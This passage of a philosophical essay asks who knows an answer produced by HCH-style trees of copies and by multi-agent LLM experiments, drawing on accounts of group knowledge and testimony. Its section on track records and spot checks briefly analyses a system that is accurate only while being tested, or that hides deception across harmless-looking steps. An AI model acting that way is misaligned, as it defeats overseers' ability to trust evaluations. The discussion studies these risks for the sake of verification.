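The controlled groups also did 13 percentage points better on average than agents that had all the facts but no discussion. The difference was larger on a second set of tasks, about planning trips, where agents with all the facts averaged 37%, agents taking turns 50%, and the best controller 67%. An agent can have all the relevant facts and still not work out what they imply, a failure that logical omniscience rules out by definition.

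Consilience also compares the possible next steps before taking one, and replaces the controller's choice if another would be much better by its measure of a good discussion. This gives a statistical guarantee about the controller's choices, but Babu and colleagues point out that it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. This comparison seems to add little accuracy, since the fixed rules averaged 82% on the same 12 models without it. Much of the benefit probably comes from asking for facts. When Babu and colleagues removed one type of step at a time, accuracy fell most without the step that brings in quiet agents.

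With the controller, the share of agents that voted correctly nearly matched the share of tasks that the group got right. So when a group succeeded, almost all its members had the answer, and they could all read the messages containing the evidence for it. If the agents can know things at all, even a summative account could say that such a group knows the answer. The controller works by ending the situation that interests philosophers, in which a group has a truth that none of its members has.

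### A million moves without an error

Other experiments divide the work without hiding any facts. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves.

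A separate agent running GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small model, chose each move. The agent saw a general strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It replied with the next move and the resulting position, and the next agent received both. No agent saw more of the solution than this.

Because one mistake would ruin the solution, Meyerson and colleagues asked for each move several times, until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. They discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these often came from confused reasoning. Let p be the probability that a single answer is right and k the lead that an answer needs. In the worst case, where all the wrong answers are the same, the vote selects the right move with probability

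pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If one answer in a thousand is wrong, the chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is practically zero without voting, about 35% if the winning answer needs a lead of two votes, and 99.9% if it needs a lead of three. These figures assume that errors are independent. That wasn't entirely true, since a few moves were unusually error-prone and one needed 18 rounds, but the system still made every move correctly.

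No agent produced or saw the whole solution, but unlike in a hidden profile, no agent lacked a fact that another had. The strategy and the current position determine all the remaining moves, so in standard logics of knowledge each agent already knows the rest of the solution. In practice, models that try to write out the whole solution alone start to fail at around six disks. Dividing the work and voting on each step made up for the agents' limited and unreliable reasoning.

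The result shows that many narrow steps can form a very reliable process, which would matter to a process reliabilist. It is less useful as an example of a truth that nobody knows, because the researchers also had the strategy and could calculate the correct move at every step, which is how they measured the error rates. They distinguish *execution*, which is following a plan, from *insight*, which is coming up with one, and they supplied the plan. Yudkowsky's doubts about a tree of people inventing a new optimisation method were mainly about insight, so this experiment hardly affects them.

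Meyerson and colleagues have also tried a version closer to HCH, the proposed tree of copies of one person. Some agents repeatedly split a problem into two simpler ones, while others vote on how to split it and how to combine the answers. Early results on multiplying large numbers were promising, but the researchers don't know whether it is feasible to find small enough steps for every important problem.

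### Summaries of books the judges hadn't read

An earlier OpenAI experiment used a tree for a less clearly defined task, summarising novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), whose team Christiano helped manage, trained the language model GPT-3 to do this. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, at a time, and the training books averaged more than 100,000 words. A program therefore cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the whole book.

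People trained the model by writing their own summaries and choosing between the model's attempts. They judged each attempt only against its immediate input, either a passage or a set of lower-level summaries. This let them supervise summaries of books they hadn't read. Reading a whole book took more than 12 hours on average, while judging a pair of summaries took a few minutes.

To test the final summaries, Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 in full. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, a score that readers also gave to some summaries written by people. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than those written by people. They also scored lower than the summaries of individual parts, because mistakes accumulated from one level of the tree to the next.

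Some mistakes came from missing context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that it was for marriage. A judge who compared the summary with that passage alone might well have approved it.

Information can also be lost without any node making an obvious mistake. Wu and colleagues describe a book in which small details gradually suggest growing love or resentment. Each detail may be too minor to include in a chapter summary, although together they form a major theme. The nodes at the bottom of the tree would have enough information between them to identify the theme, but that information would never reach the root. Agents in HiddenBench didn't mention facts they could have shared freely, whereas each node in the tree has to leave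 things out and cannot determine which details will matter later.

Newer models no longer need a tree to read a novel, because some, such as DeepSeek-V4, can take in about a million tokens at once. But reading a whole book still takes people a long time, so they still need a way to check long summaries without doing so.

A high score indicates that a summary is accurate, but it doesn't establish that the tree knew what happened in the book. People who had read the book gave the scores, whereas for many of the questions people might put to HCH, nobody would have independent access to the answer. Judges could then check only whether each node had done well with what it was given. They made the same check during training, and it could miss a mistake like the one about marriage.

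## Who knows the tree's answer on each account

Suppose someone asks HCH, the tree of copies of one person, to multiply 351 by 5019. The copy at the root asks one copy for 351 × 5000 and another for 351 × 19. They reply 1,755,000 and 6,669. The root adds these and answers 1,761,669, which is right, but it hasn't checked either copy's number.

Who knows the answer depends partly on bandwidth, which is how much one node may see at a time. In a high-bandwidth tree, each node can read long messages and think about them for minutes or hours. In a low-bandwidth tree, each node sees only a few words or digits at a time, but it can pass longer messages to other nodes without opening them. If the answer is a forty-page legal opinion, the root of a low-bandwidth tree sends it out without reading it, and no other node has read all of it either.

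Gilbert, Hardwig, Bird and Lackey developed their accounts for people and institutions, not for HCH, so most of the verdicts that follow are inferences from their accounts rather than views they have published.

### Whether the copies form a group

Kallestrup distinguishes groups from collections of people who merely have something in common, such as the 12 Swedish students in a university department. A squash club is a group because its members fill positions that depend on one another. The treasurer prepares the budget, the chair approves it and the secretary spends the money. The members must also intend to play their roles, partly because they expect the others to play theirs.

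The tree has this kind of structure, since each copy's position depends on who can ask it questions and whom it can ask. The copies never meet, but the physicist and the mathematician in Bird's research team also have no contact while they work, after planning their project together. The person in HCH can likewise make a plan before the copying, and every copy will remember it. Each copy also has unusually good grounds for expecting the others to do their part, because they are the same person with the same instructions. It also doesn't seem to matter that a copy may exist for only an hour, since a jury doesn't last long either.

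It is less clear that the copies are people. Kallestrup discusses only groups of human beings, whereas Christiano defined HCH in terms of a machine that perfectly imitates how the person would answer. The machine might simulate the person in such detail that there are many thinkers, or it might produce the same answers in some other way. The second possibility is easy to imagine in a low-bandwidth tree, because a node can receive only a limited number of different inputs. In principle, someone could record the person's response to each input and replace every copy with the resulting table, and the tree would give the same answers without any people in it.

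Even if the copies are a group, the group does not necessarily think. *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* argues that thinking can be spread over many people without the group itself thinking. For the group to think, it would need mental states beyond those of its members, and these states would have to be about something in their own right, not just because observers interpret them that way.

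### Pooled facts and worked-out conclusions

The logic of distributed knowledge applies even if the copies don't form a group in Kallestrup's sense, but it explains little of what the tree achieves when it multiplies. At the start, all the copies have the same memories, so the same possible worlds are open to each of them. Distributed knowledge depends on the intersection of these sets of worlds, and because the sets are identical, their intersection is the same set. A million copies therefore have distributed knowledge of exactly what one copy knows. In symbols, if the relation ∼ₐ is the same for every copy a in the group G, then D_G φ is true if and only if a knows φ. The copies receive different questions, but a request to multiply 351 by 19 contains no information about the result.

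Standard logics of knowledge treat agents as logically omniscient, which means they know everything true in every possible world. Since 351 × 5019 is 1,761,669 in every possible world, these logics imply that each copy knows the product before anyone does any arithmetic, and that the root learns nothing about it when the two replies arrive.

The logic is more informative when the nodes read different things. Suppose a tenant wants to end a long lease early. One node reads a clause that allows this if the lift is out of order for more than 30 days. Another reads in the attached repair log that the lift was out of order for 45 days. Neither node can tell whether the tenant may leave, but she may leave in every world consistent with what both nodes have read. So they have distributed knowledge that she may leave, just as the museum guards have distributed knowledge that Mara was on duty. If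 a single high-bandwidth node read the whole lease, pooling would add nothing. Low bandwidth makes it more common for knowledge to be split between nodes because each node reads less.

The two nodes have this distributed knowledge even if the root never asks about the lift, and even if the relevant clauses are far too long for a low-bandwidth node to pass on in a form that others could read. Galimullin and Kuijer mention definitions that would limit each member to five seconds of speech, or to statements below a certain complexity, but they don't develop them. A limit on complexity would describe a low-bandwidth tree better than either of the usual definitions.

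Standard logic therefore captures the facts that the nodes pool but not the inferences they make. Algorithmic knowledge, which depends on what an agent's own algorithm outputs, fits those inferences better. If asked whether the product is 1,761,669, a copy with only a few seconds to think would output "?", while the whole tree would output "Yes". Unlike the guards, the tree runs a shared procedure.

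The tree has algorithmic knowledge only if it counts as a single agent, and the definition can't settle whether it does. Its procedure must also be sound, because a tree of careless copies could output "Yes" for a wrong product.

*Collective Practical Knowledge Is a Fragmented Interrogative Capacity* proposes a similar account of skills, in which a group knows how to do a task when its members know parts of the answer to the question of how to do it, and together these parts enable the group to answer that question. This resembles how HCH works. But a tree could know how to multiply large numbers, in this sense, without knowing this particular product.

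### Whether copies can commit themselves jointly

On Gilbert's account, the tree believes its answer only if the copies are jointly committed to it. If the person decided before the copying to stand by whatever the root says, every copy would remember the decision, but each would have only a personal commitment, which it could cancel by changing its mind. Nobody can cancel a joint commitment alone. The copies would have to make that commitment after the copying, when there is more than one of them.

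The copies have an advantage over strangers because a copy that is ready to commit itself can infer that the others are ready too, and that they have made the same inference about it. The copies might therefore have common knowledge of their readiness without communicating. But Gilbert also requires them to express that readiness openly, so ten friends who could all predict one another's preference for Banff would still not have decided to camp there.

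The messages in the tree might count as expressions of readiness. A copy that replies that 351 × 19 is 6,669 is acting somewhat like Joe when he remarks to Karen that it is a lovely day. But Joe hears Karen agree, whereas the copy may never learn whether the root accepted its figure. It is even less likely to receive the final answer, because it has finished its work by then and may no longer exist.

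The copies could solve this problem by agreeing in advance to accept whatever the root says, as members of a group can commit themselves to their leader's views. The agreement would take only a few words, so they could make it even at low bandwidth. The tree could then believe a legal opinion that no copy had read in full. Without such an agreement, the tree has no group belief in Gilbert's sense. Even with one, it would know the answer only if the answer was true and the group was justified in believing it.

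### Whether the tree filters for truth

Bird's account doesn't require the copies to agree to anything. The tree's answers are statements, as he requires, and both the user and other nodes rely on them. The copies also depend on one another. Bird thinks the division of labour unites scientists because they have different skills, whereas the copies all have the same skills and need one another because no copy has enough time, or can see enough, to do the whole job.

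Pharr offers a way to judge whether this is enough. He calls the dependence among the physicists in his comparison convergent, because their work goes into a single shared result. In convergent work, members can start where others stopped, pool their results, or revise their work in response to one another. The copies' work is clearly convergent, since they work in sequence and pool their results, although they may do little revising. By this standard, the tree is more integrated than the community of epistemologists that Pharr studied.

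Bird's requirement of a mechanism for filtering out falsehoods is harder to meet. The definition of HCH doesn't include one, so the tree has a filter only if the person thinks to check her copies' work. Asking a second copy the same question doesn't help if the copies are exact, because someone who thinks that seven eights are 54 will think so at every node. In the experiment by Meyerson and colleagues, voting led to a million correct moves because the agents' errors were mostly independent.

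A useful check has to reach the answer by a different method. For example, 351 is divisible by nine, so the product and the sum of its digits must be too. The digits of 1,761,669 add up to 36, which passes. If the root had written 1,761,659, the digits would add up to 35 and the check would catch the mistake. But it would miss two swapped digits, as in 1,761,696.

Christiano wanted to use low bandwidth as a safeguard against inputs that might make a copy behave badly. It doesn't prevent honest mistakes, and it may hide them, because a node that sees only a few digits of a number can't notice that the number is far too large.

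If the checks are good enough, Bird could say that the tree knows its answer, even if it is a legal opinion that no node has read in full. Povich says that a community's knowledge can depend on articles, laboratories and the internet as well as people's minds, and the tree's knowledge could likewise depend on its unopened messages. If the person never checks anything, the tree doesn't meet Bird's conditions, however many copies it has.

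### What the root believes

Lackey would ask which copies are operative members. The root is the obvious candidate, because it decides what the tree will answer. If every copy were operative, the tree would rarely believe its own answers, since most copies never receive them.

A high-bandwidth root reads the product and believes it. It seems to be justified in trusting its copies, because it knows their abilities and intentions as well as it knows its own. But it can't use the copies to check whether it is wrong about itself. Lackey also requires that the answer would still be sufficiently probable after a full and rational discussion of the members' evidence. Suppose the copy that multiplied 351 by 19 was unsure of its result but didn't say so. The root has done nothing wrong, but the tree might still fail Lackey's condition, because such a discussion would reveal the copy's doubts.

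A low-bandwidth root can still read and believe a short answer, such as "yes, the tenant may leave", though its best reason may be that the tree usually gets such questions right. It can't believe the contents of a forty-page opinion that it hasn't read. It may know only that *if* the other copies have done their work, the opinion contains the right answer. Hiller and Randall point out that members of groups with collective knowledge often know conditional statements like this. They think people form such groups partly because individuals may be unable to learn some important facts alone. On Lackey's account, the tree doesn't know what the opinion says, because the root, its operative member, doesn't believe it.

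Copies also cause an odd problem for simple summative accounts. The copies all remember what the person had for breakfast, so on these accounts the tree would know it too. Lackey thinks such claims about a group can be true but uninteresting. Kallestrup reports her example of a philosophy department that believes the best hummus in Chicago is at Whole Foods, because the philosophers do. He suggests a summative account should count only what members know in their role as members, which would exclude the memory of breakfast.

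Kallestrup allows a team to know something that no member knows. He thinks Bird's physicist and mathematician could easily recover their result from memory if they got in touch, and that the team therefore already believes it. A huge number of copies that had each seen a few words of a legal opinion couldn't easily reconstruct it, even if they still existed. So he would probably deny that a low-bandwidth tree knows what the opinion says, but he could accept that a high-bandwidth tree knows the product because its root does.

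Hardwig's question is whether the root can know an answer without having the evidence for it. His scientist D learns two claims from colleagues, sees what they imply together and checks neither, just as the root does with the two numbers. Hardwig would let us say either that the root knows the product "vicariously" or that the copies know it as a community, and he didn't choose between them. The first is easier to accept here than in his example of the physicists, because many of them couldn't have followed their colleagues' reasoning, while the root could have done all the arithmetic itself with more time. The root can't know the contents of the unread opinion vicariously, since it has no belief about them, so either the copies know them together or nobody does.

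### One person's knowledge or a team's

Pritchard (2022), in *Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge*, argues that a person knows something only if her own abilities play a significant part, though not necessarily the main one, in explaining why she got it right. On his view, a belief caused by a brain lesion isn't knowledge, even if the lesion reliably produces true beliefs.

He distinguishes three ways in which other people can contribute to knowledge:

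- *Socially facilitated knowledge* belongs to one person who had help. A scientist might rely on a colleague for the calibration readings of her equipment. She knows her colleague's credentials and would notice an obvious error.
- *Socially extended knowledge* also belongs to one person, but her colleague's thinking has become part of her own. This might happen after years of close work in which they constantly respond to each other.
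- *Distributed knowledge*, in Pritchard's sense, belongs to a team, and it may be that no member has it.

Logicians use "distributed knowledge" differently, to mean whatever follows from the members' combined information, whether or not anybody has done anything to deserve credit. The two nodes that read different parts of the lease have distributed knowledge in this sense before they report to the root, but they wouldn't have it in Pritchard's sense, because nobody has yet reached a conclusion.

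In a high-bandwidth tree, the root's knowledge of the product is at least socially facilitated and might also be socially extended. The root is the knower in both cases. Pritchard bases the idea of socially extended knowledge on the philosopher Andy Clark's conditions for counting a notebook as part of someone's memory: the person can rely on having it with her and normally uses it, trusts what it says more or less automatically, and can easily look things up in it. Copies could meet all of these conditions, and asking one is a lot like thinking for longer oneself, but a single question and answer involves much less interaction than years of working together.

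A low-bandwidth root that forwards an unread opinion deserves little credit for what the opinion says, and it has no belief that could be correct. If anyone knows the answer, it must be the team. Pritchard thinks that anyone who credits a team with knowledge has to show that an explanation in terms of individuals is inadequate. He is cautious even about physics experiments with huge teams and no single person in charge. He also points out that a team with knowledge would have to be an agent with its own beliefs. The unread opinion seems to meet his first requirement, since no individual knows what it says, but that is equally compatible with nobody knowing it, including the team.

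*Evaluating distributed cognition* is more favourable to the team. It extends the idea of credit so that a success can count as knowledge when it is due to a team's abilities. A low-bandwidth tree could meet this standard if it was right because its copies were careful and the work was well divided.

Pritchard's doubts about teams draw on an argument by K. Brad Wray. When a member of a research team turns out to have falsified data, the others insist that the blame is that person's alone. Wray takes this to show that responsibility in teams belongs to individuals. This argument is harder to apply to HCH. We can say which copy got 351 × 19 wrong, but the root can hardly blame that copy alone, because the root would have made the same mistake if given the same question.

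### The verdicts side by side

The table gives the verdicts for two cases: a high-bandwidth tree whose root reads the product, and a low-bandwidth tree whose root sends out a long opinion without reading it. In both cases, the answer is assumed to be true.

| Account | Product, high bandwidth | Unread opinion, low bandwidth | Basis for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed knowledge in logic | Every copy knows it from the start | The copies have distributed knowledge of whatever follows from all they have read | Follows from the published definition |
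| Algorithmic knowledge | The tree, if it is one agent and its procedure is sound | The same | Inference from a definition for single agents |
| Gilbert | No group belief without an agreement among the copies | The same | Inference |
| Bird | The tree, if its checks are reliable | The same | Inference |
| Lackey | The tree, if the root's belief meets her conditions | Nobody | Inference |
| Kallestrup | The tree, through its root | Probably nobody | Inference |
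| Hardwig | The root, or the copies together | The copies together, or nobody | Inference from options he left open |
| Pritchard | The root | The team, or nobody | Inference, though the demand for proof of a team's knowledge is his |

In published writing about systems like HCH, Christiano treated a system's answers as its beliefs. That would make both answers beliefs of the tree, but he did not define knowledge.

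### Keeping a transcript

If the tree keeps a transcript of every question and answer, the copies' distributed knowledge stays the same, because the transcript doesn't change what their information implies. It doesn't create a joint commitment either. The transcript matters more on Bird's account, because people can look up the answer after the copies have gone and check the work for mistakes.

Hiller and Randall would go further, since they think a printout can itself be a group's knowledge. They tentatively suggest that a conclusion a system has printed and sent to someone is like a belief that a person is actively using. The tree's final answer would be like this, and the earlier steps in the transcript would be more like facts stored in memory. They also include what a group could very easily infer among its beliefs, so the group might still believe the product if the tree stopped just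 before the root added its two numbers.

It is less obvious which group would have this knowledge. For Hiller and Randall, a group must be organised to use the information it holds, and the copies may no longer exist. The laboratory that ran the tree is the better candidate if its staff routinely consult such transcripts.

Kallestrup disagrees about records. The research team in his example could lose its library and keep its knowledge. With HCH, the transcript may outlast the copies. On his view, whatever the tree knew would then be lost with the copies, and the transcript would only put its readers in a position to find it out.

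On Lackey's account, the transcript makes no difference until an operative member reads it and comes to believe the answer. Reading it may be impractical. If each copy asks ten others for help, and the tree extends six levels below the root, it has 1,111,111 nodes. Someone who spent one minute on each node's work would need more than two years to read the transcript, even without sleeping.

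## Whether an answer that no one knows can be trusted

A tenant who gets a forty-page legal opinion from HCH mainly wants to know whether she can act on it. Bird, Lackey and others would disagree about whether anyone knows what the opinion says. Their disagreement matters to her only if an answer has to come from a knower to be trusted, which philosophers of testimony have long debated.

### Learning from someone who doesn't know

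Robert Audi, among others, holds that a speaker can pass on knowledge by testimony only if she has it herself. Lackey compares testimony, on this view, to a line of people passing buckets of water, where nobody can pass on a full bucket without having one.

People can relay messages they don't understand. In *On Testimony and Transmission*, Carter and Nickel describe Rupert, who has laryngitis and gets his eight-year-old son Ian to phone their internet provider. Ian repeats the instructions, which mean nothing to him, and Rupert fixes the connection. A defender of Audi's view can answer that Ian is working like an answering machine and isn't testifying. One could say the same of a low-bandwidth root that sends out an opinion without reading it. But Ian's instructions come from a technician who knows the answer, while the root's opinion may not come from anyone who does.

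Lackey's best-known counterexample, which is harder to dismiss, concerns Stella, a creationist schoolteacher. She admits that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her and thinks a teacher should present what the evidence supports. After consulting reliable books, she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Her pupils seem to learn this from her, although she doesn't believe it and so doesn't know it herself.

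One reply is that although Stella lacked the knowledge she passed on, the biologists behind her books had it. Carter and Nickel therefore describe a case in which no one who passes on the result believes it. Three devout physicists receive unconditional grants from a religious foundation. Each expects to show that a certain particle, whose existence would be strong evidence against their religion, doesn't appear. One of them observes it and submits the result to *Nature*. The other two referee the paper and replicate the result, but none of the three comes to believe that the particle exists. When Stella teaches the result to her physics class, the students seem to learn that the particle exists from people who all think it doesn't.

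The physicists still know a good deal, including what their instruments recorded and what the theory implies about such readings. So the case supports the limited conclusion that people can learn a result nobody before them believed, as long as others knew the pieces and combined them properly. This also describes HCH when it works well.

Audi also objects that if Stella would teach anything the school required, her pupils are right only because the school happened to require the truth, which is too fragile for knowledge. If the pupils also have reason to think the school insists on the truth, they know, but not from her testimony alone. Carter and Nickel avoid the problem by letting Stella choose what to teach in her physics class. The objection still applies to any source that aims to please. A tree whose copies told the tenant what she hoped to hear might be right this time, but she would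 be unwise to rely on it.

### Whether it matters that the group knows

In *Collective Testimony and Collective Knowledge*, Faulkner extends the dispute to groups. On Lackey's view, someone can learn from a UN commission's report that the birth rate is rising if the statement is true and reliable, and the reader understands it, believes it, has some reason to trust it and has no undefeated reason to doubt it. None of these conditions concerns what the commission knows. If the report only has to be true and reliable, a reader can ignore the debate about whether groups can know things.

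Tyler Burge defends the other side by comparing testimony with memory. Someone who remembers a theorem but has forgotten the proof can still be justified in believing it, because of the reasons she had when she worked it out. Burge thinks a hearer's belief similarly rests on the speaker's reasons, even if the hearer never learns them. On this view, there must be knowledge somewhere in the chain of speakers.

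But Burge allows that the chain may, in an abstract sense, have this knowledge collectively. Faulkner illustrates the idea with the navigation team of the USS Palau. Suppose the man who plots the ship's position is convinced that all depth measurements are wrong, but still uses them as the procedure requires. The head of navigation can learn the position from him, because his colleagues supplied good measurements and he combined them correctly. This makes Burge's requirement much easier for HCH to meet. Each copy knows what its part of the lease says, and if the copies combined the parts correctly, the tenant can rely on what they know between them.

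Faulkner thinks neither position is a complete account. He argues that there need not be a knower, because someone who finds Dr N's forgotten article can learn her result from it even though, in his view, the scientific community did not know the result in the meantime. Against Lackey, he uses Boaz Miller's example about the physicist Arthur Eddington. In 1919, *The New York Times* reported that Eddington's photographs of an eclipse had confirmed Einstein's general theory of relativity. In the version of events Faulkner follows, Eddington had discarded, without a good reason, 18 photographic plates that would have reversed the result. Faulkner compares this report with an identical one printed after an experiment that really had succeeded. He considers the two reports equally reliable, since the theory is true either way, yet a reader seems better entitled to believe the theory if the experiment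 succeeded.

A process reliabilist could agree with him about the readers. Someone who discards inconvenient plates would have announced the same result if the theory had been false, so the process behind the report was unreliable even though the theory was true. Faulkner notes that some reliabilists consider the whole process instead of just the statement. If they are right, reliability alone can still determine whether the answer can be trusted, but the tenant has to ask what answer the tree would have produced if the truth had been different.

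Faulkner thinks that the evidence and arguments for a result can support it whether or not anyone believes it. A reader can then come to know the result as long as the group has access to that support. Dr N's article meets this condition because it is in the library and some living scientists would understand it. In HCH, the tenant can learn from an opinion that nobody knows if someone keeps the transcript and there are people who could follow each part. If someone deletes the transcript, the only support left is in the opinion itself. Lackey could say that deleting it makes no difference, since the opinion still came from a reliable tree.

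### Conclusions that scientists don't believe

Scientists sometimes publish conclusions they don't believe. Dang and Bright (2021) argue in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors* that this can be proper. They imagine Zahra, a scientist who spends months investigating a new hypothesis by the best methods of her field. She knows that existing research, on balance, doesn't support the hypothesis, and she doesn't think she has proved it, but she publishes a paper and defends it in talks. Later studies show that the hypothesis is false. Dang and Bright think Zahra behaved as a scientist should.

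They also discuss the physicist William Henry Bragg, who argued between 1907 and 1912 that X-rays and gamma rays consist mainly of particles of matter. In *Nature* he wrote of "experimental proof", but in a private 1910 letter he called his theory only the best model available. In 1912 an experiment with crystals showed that X-rays behave as waves. The letter suggests caution more than disbelief, so Bragg is a weaker example than Zahra in that respect.

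Bragg's case does show how a false conclusion can benefit a field. He worked with high-energy X-rays, which he saw behaving like particles, while his critic Charles Barkla worked with low-energy ones, which behaved more like waves. Because both men published, physicists could eventually discover that the energy of X-rays depends on how they are produced.

Dang and Bright therefore propose a less demanding standard. A scientist may publish a conclusion that would be justified if her only evidence were her own properly conducted study and the literature her field expects her to consider. She may publish it even if she has other evidence against it, including the knowledge that studies like hers are often wrong.

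This standard would suit messages inside the tree, where a copy might usefully report a conjecture it doubts so that another copy can test it. It doesn't suit the answer the tenant receives. Dang and Bright discuss only what scientists tell one another, and they say that reports to governments, such as those on climate change, have to meet a different standard. A field can also tolerate false papers because other scientists later test them. If the tenant will act on HCH's answer straight away, the testing has to happen inside the tree before the root replies.

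### What a knower adds

People expect someone who knows to give correct answers and to notice when new evidence undermines them. Suppose one copy reads a letter at the back of the lease that cancels the clause about the lift, while another copy relies on that clause. A lawyer who read the whole file would probably notice the conflict without being told to look for it. In a low-bandwidth tree, some copy has to ask whether anything cancels the clause, and the person may not have thought of that. If the law changes after the root has replied, there may be no copy left to notice. The tenant could tell a new tree about the change, but only if she realised that it mattered. Human lawyers miss such things too, so this is a difference of degree.

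HCH does better with follow-up questions, since all it does is answer questions. If the tenant asks whether she will get her deposit back, a new tree of copies can work out the answer even if none of them knew it beforehand.

The tree has a harder time explaining why it gave an answer. The new copies don't remember the original reasoning, so without a transcript they can only look for the best argument for the answer. Even a good argument might not reveal a mistake in the original reasoning. The tenant might learn more by asking the same question in different words and comparing the answers.

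A knower can also take responsibility. Richard Moran thinks that a speaker who tells someone something assures them of it, and that she can properly do so only if she knows it or justifiably believes it. Miranda Fricker applies this idea to groups. In her example, a committee reports on the health risks of food additives, and it later emerges that food companies influenced its work. She thinks the committee has betrayed the citizens who trusted it. Faulkner objects that the committee wasn't addressing any particular citizen, so readers may be indignant but have no reason to feel personally betrayed.

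HCH fits Moran's idea better than the committee does, because it replies to the person who asked. A high-bandwidth root that multiplies two numbers could honestly assure the user that it believes its answer, but a low-bandwidth root could vouch only for how the copies had produced the opinion. In either case, the root might no longer exist by the time somebody found a mistake.

### Who takes the blame

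Wray's point that research teams blame only the member who falsified data was originally an argument against socially extended knowledge. He thinks a piece of equipment can perhaps become part of a person's thinking, but a colleague's thinking can't, because colleagues have responsibilities of their own. Pritchard replies that the knowledge in such cases belongs to one person anyway. On his view, discovering the fraud merely reveals that fewer colleagues contributed to the team's success than everyone had thought.

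Pritchard uses Wray's point to argue against the idea of knowledge that belongs to a whole team. He also mentions a referee's possible reply that people learn to assign responsibility in cases that don't involve groups, and their judgements may be wrong when they apply them to groups.

Sprevak (2022), in *Commentary on ‘Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge’*, finds a problem with Pritchard's reply to Wray. He imagines a laboratory head who has worked with an assistant for so long that the assistant's work counts as part of the head's own thinking. The assistant then becomes bored or overambitious and starts to falsify data, but is still part of the process. If that process is the head's own thinking, the head's thinking has gone wrong, and it is puzzling that people blame the assistant.

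The puzzle may partly come from treating two kinds of responsibility as one. The assistant is morally at fault for lying, while the head holds a false belief and has to correct it. People can blame the assistant for the lie and still expect the head to retract the paper.

Blame is less useful in HCH than in a laboratory. A laboratory that catches a dishonest assistant can dismiss the assistant, discard the false data and keep everyone else's results. Catching one copy lying would be a reason to doubt the whole tree, because every copy has the same character and might have lied in the same position. If the copies together designed a dangerous machine that none of them understood, as Yudkowsky feared, there might be no culprit among them. The people who built and ran the tree would have to answer for relying on it, though they couldn't vouch for each step.

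### Track records, spot checks and proofs

A user who can't find anyone who knows the answer could look for other evidence that HCH is reliable, such as a track record. If a tree has answered *n* questions, all correctly, then with 95% confidence its error rate is below about 3/*n*. A thousand correct answers would put it below 0.3%. This calculation assumes the questions are a random sample of those the tree will face. They probably aren't, since people would want HCH most for questions whose answers they can't check.

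People also cannot use a track record to detect a process that gives good answers only until they trust it. Suppose a user considers three possibilities about a system, which then answers 1,000 test questions correctly.

| The system is... | Probability before the test | Chance of 1,000 correct answers | Probability after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and always accurate | 90% | 100% | 98.9% |
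| Honest but wrong once in 100 answers | 9% | 0.004% | 0.0004% |
| Accurate only while people are testing it | 1% | 100% | 1.1% |

Passing the test practically rules out a careless system but makes a deceptive one slightly more likely. A longer test wouldn't help, but mixing test questions with real ones might, unless the system can tell which questions nobody could grade.

Such a process could arise in HCH even if every copy were honest, which is one reason Christiano wanted a system that epistemically dominates it. Users would then not have to rely on its past answers.

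Checking individual steps gives some information about how the tree works. In a tree with 1,111,111 nodes, suppose people check a random 1% of the copies' work. If 500 copies have made mistakes, the chance of missing them all is less than 1%. But if only one copy has made a mistake, the chance of missing it is 99%, even if that mistake decides the answer. Other copies could check every step, but they would tend to overlook the same things.

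Some errors wouldn't appear in any single step. The mistaken marriage proposal in Wu and colleagues' experiment, for example, was a reasonable reading of the passage the model saw. A deceptive process could also spread its work over many steps that each look harmless.

A proof in a formal language is much stronger evidence. A computer can check every step, however long the proof is, and nobody has to understand the argument. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why, so it works even if the author is trying to deceive people. With such a proof, people can trust the answer to a question like 351 × 5019 even if nobody already knows it.

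A formal proof can remove the need for anyone to understand the argument, but it establishes only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, so somebody still has to understand the question and what the assumptions mean. In the tenant's case, a computer can check that 45 days without a lift is more than 30, but not whether the lease means 30 days in a row or whether the repair log is accurate. A deceptive author could also choose definitions that make a theorem weaker than it looks, or report only the true theorems that suit its purpose.

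### A conference that requires an explanation

In addition to a correct proof, every submission to the 2027 Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, needs a video in which an author explains the paper. STOC added this requirement because, according to its *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to produce papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them.

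STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call for a 20 to 30 minute video on the problem, the main ideas behind the proofs and the difficulties the authors overcame. At least one listed author must appear on screen and present the work, although AI may help prepare the slides. The organisers treat a paper without a video as withdrawn. STOC's *Call for Papers* requires all listed authors to be human and makes them responsible for the submission.

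The organisers' reasons mostly concern what someone who understands a result can do besides being right about it. They want STOC to be a place where researchers learn from one another, which doesn't work if speakers can't answer basic questions about their own papers. They also think authors should be willing to stand behind their work.

The paper must contain all the proofs, and reviewers needn't watch the video, which isn't meant to establish that the theorems are true. But STOC allows reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits, so the conference could turn away a correct proof because its authors couldn't explain it.

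The organisers call the new policies experiments. The video doesn't require full knowledge of the proof, since an author could explain the main ideas well without having checked every step. Hardwig's physicists could likewise discuss their result while relying on colleagues for parts of it. A high-bandwidth root could probably give a similar explanation of how its copies' answers fit together, but a low-bandwidth root couldn't explain an opinion it had never read.
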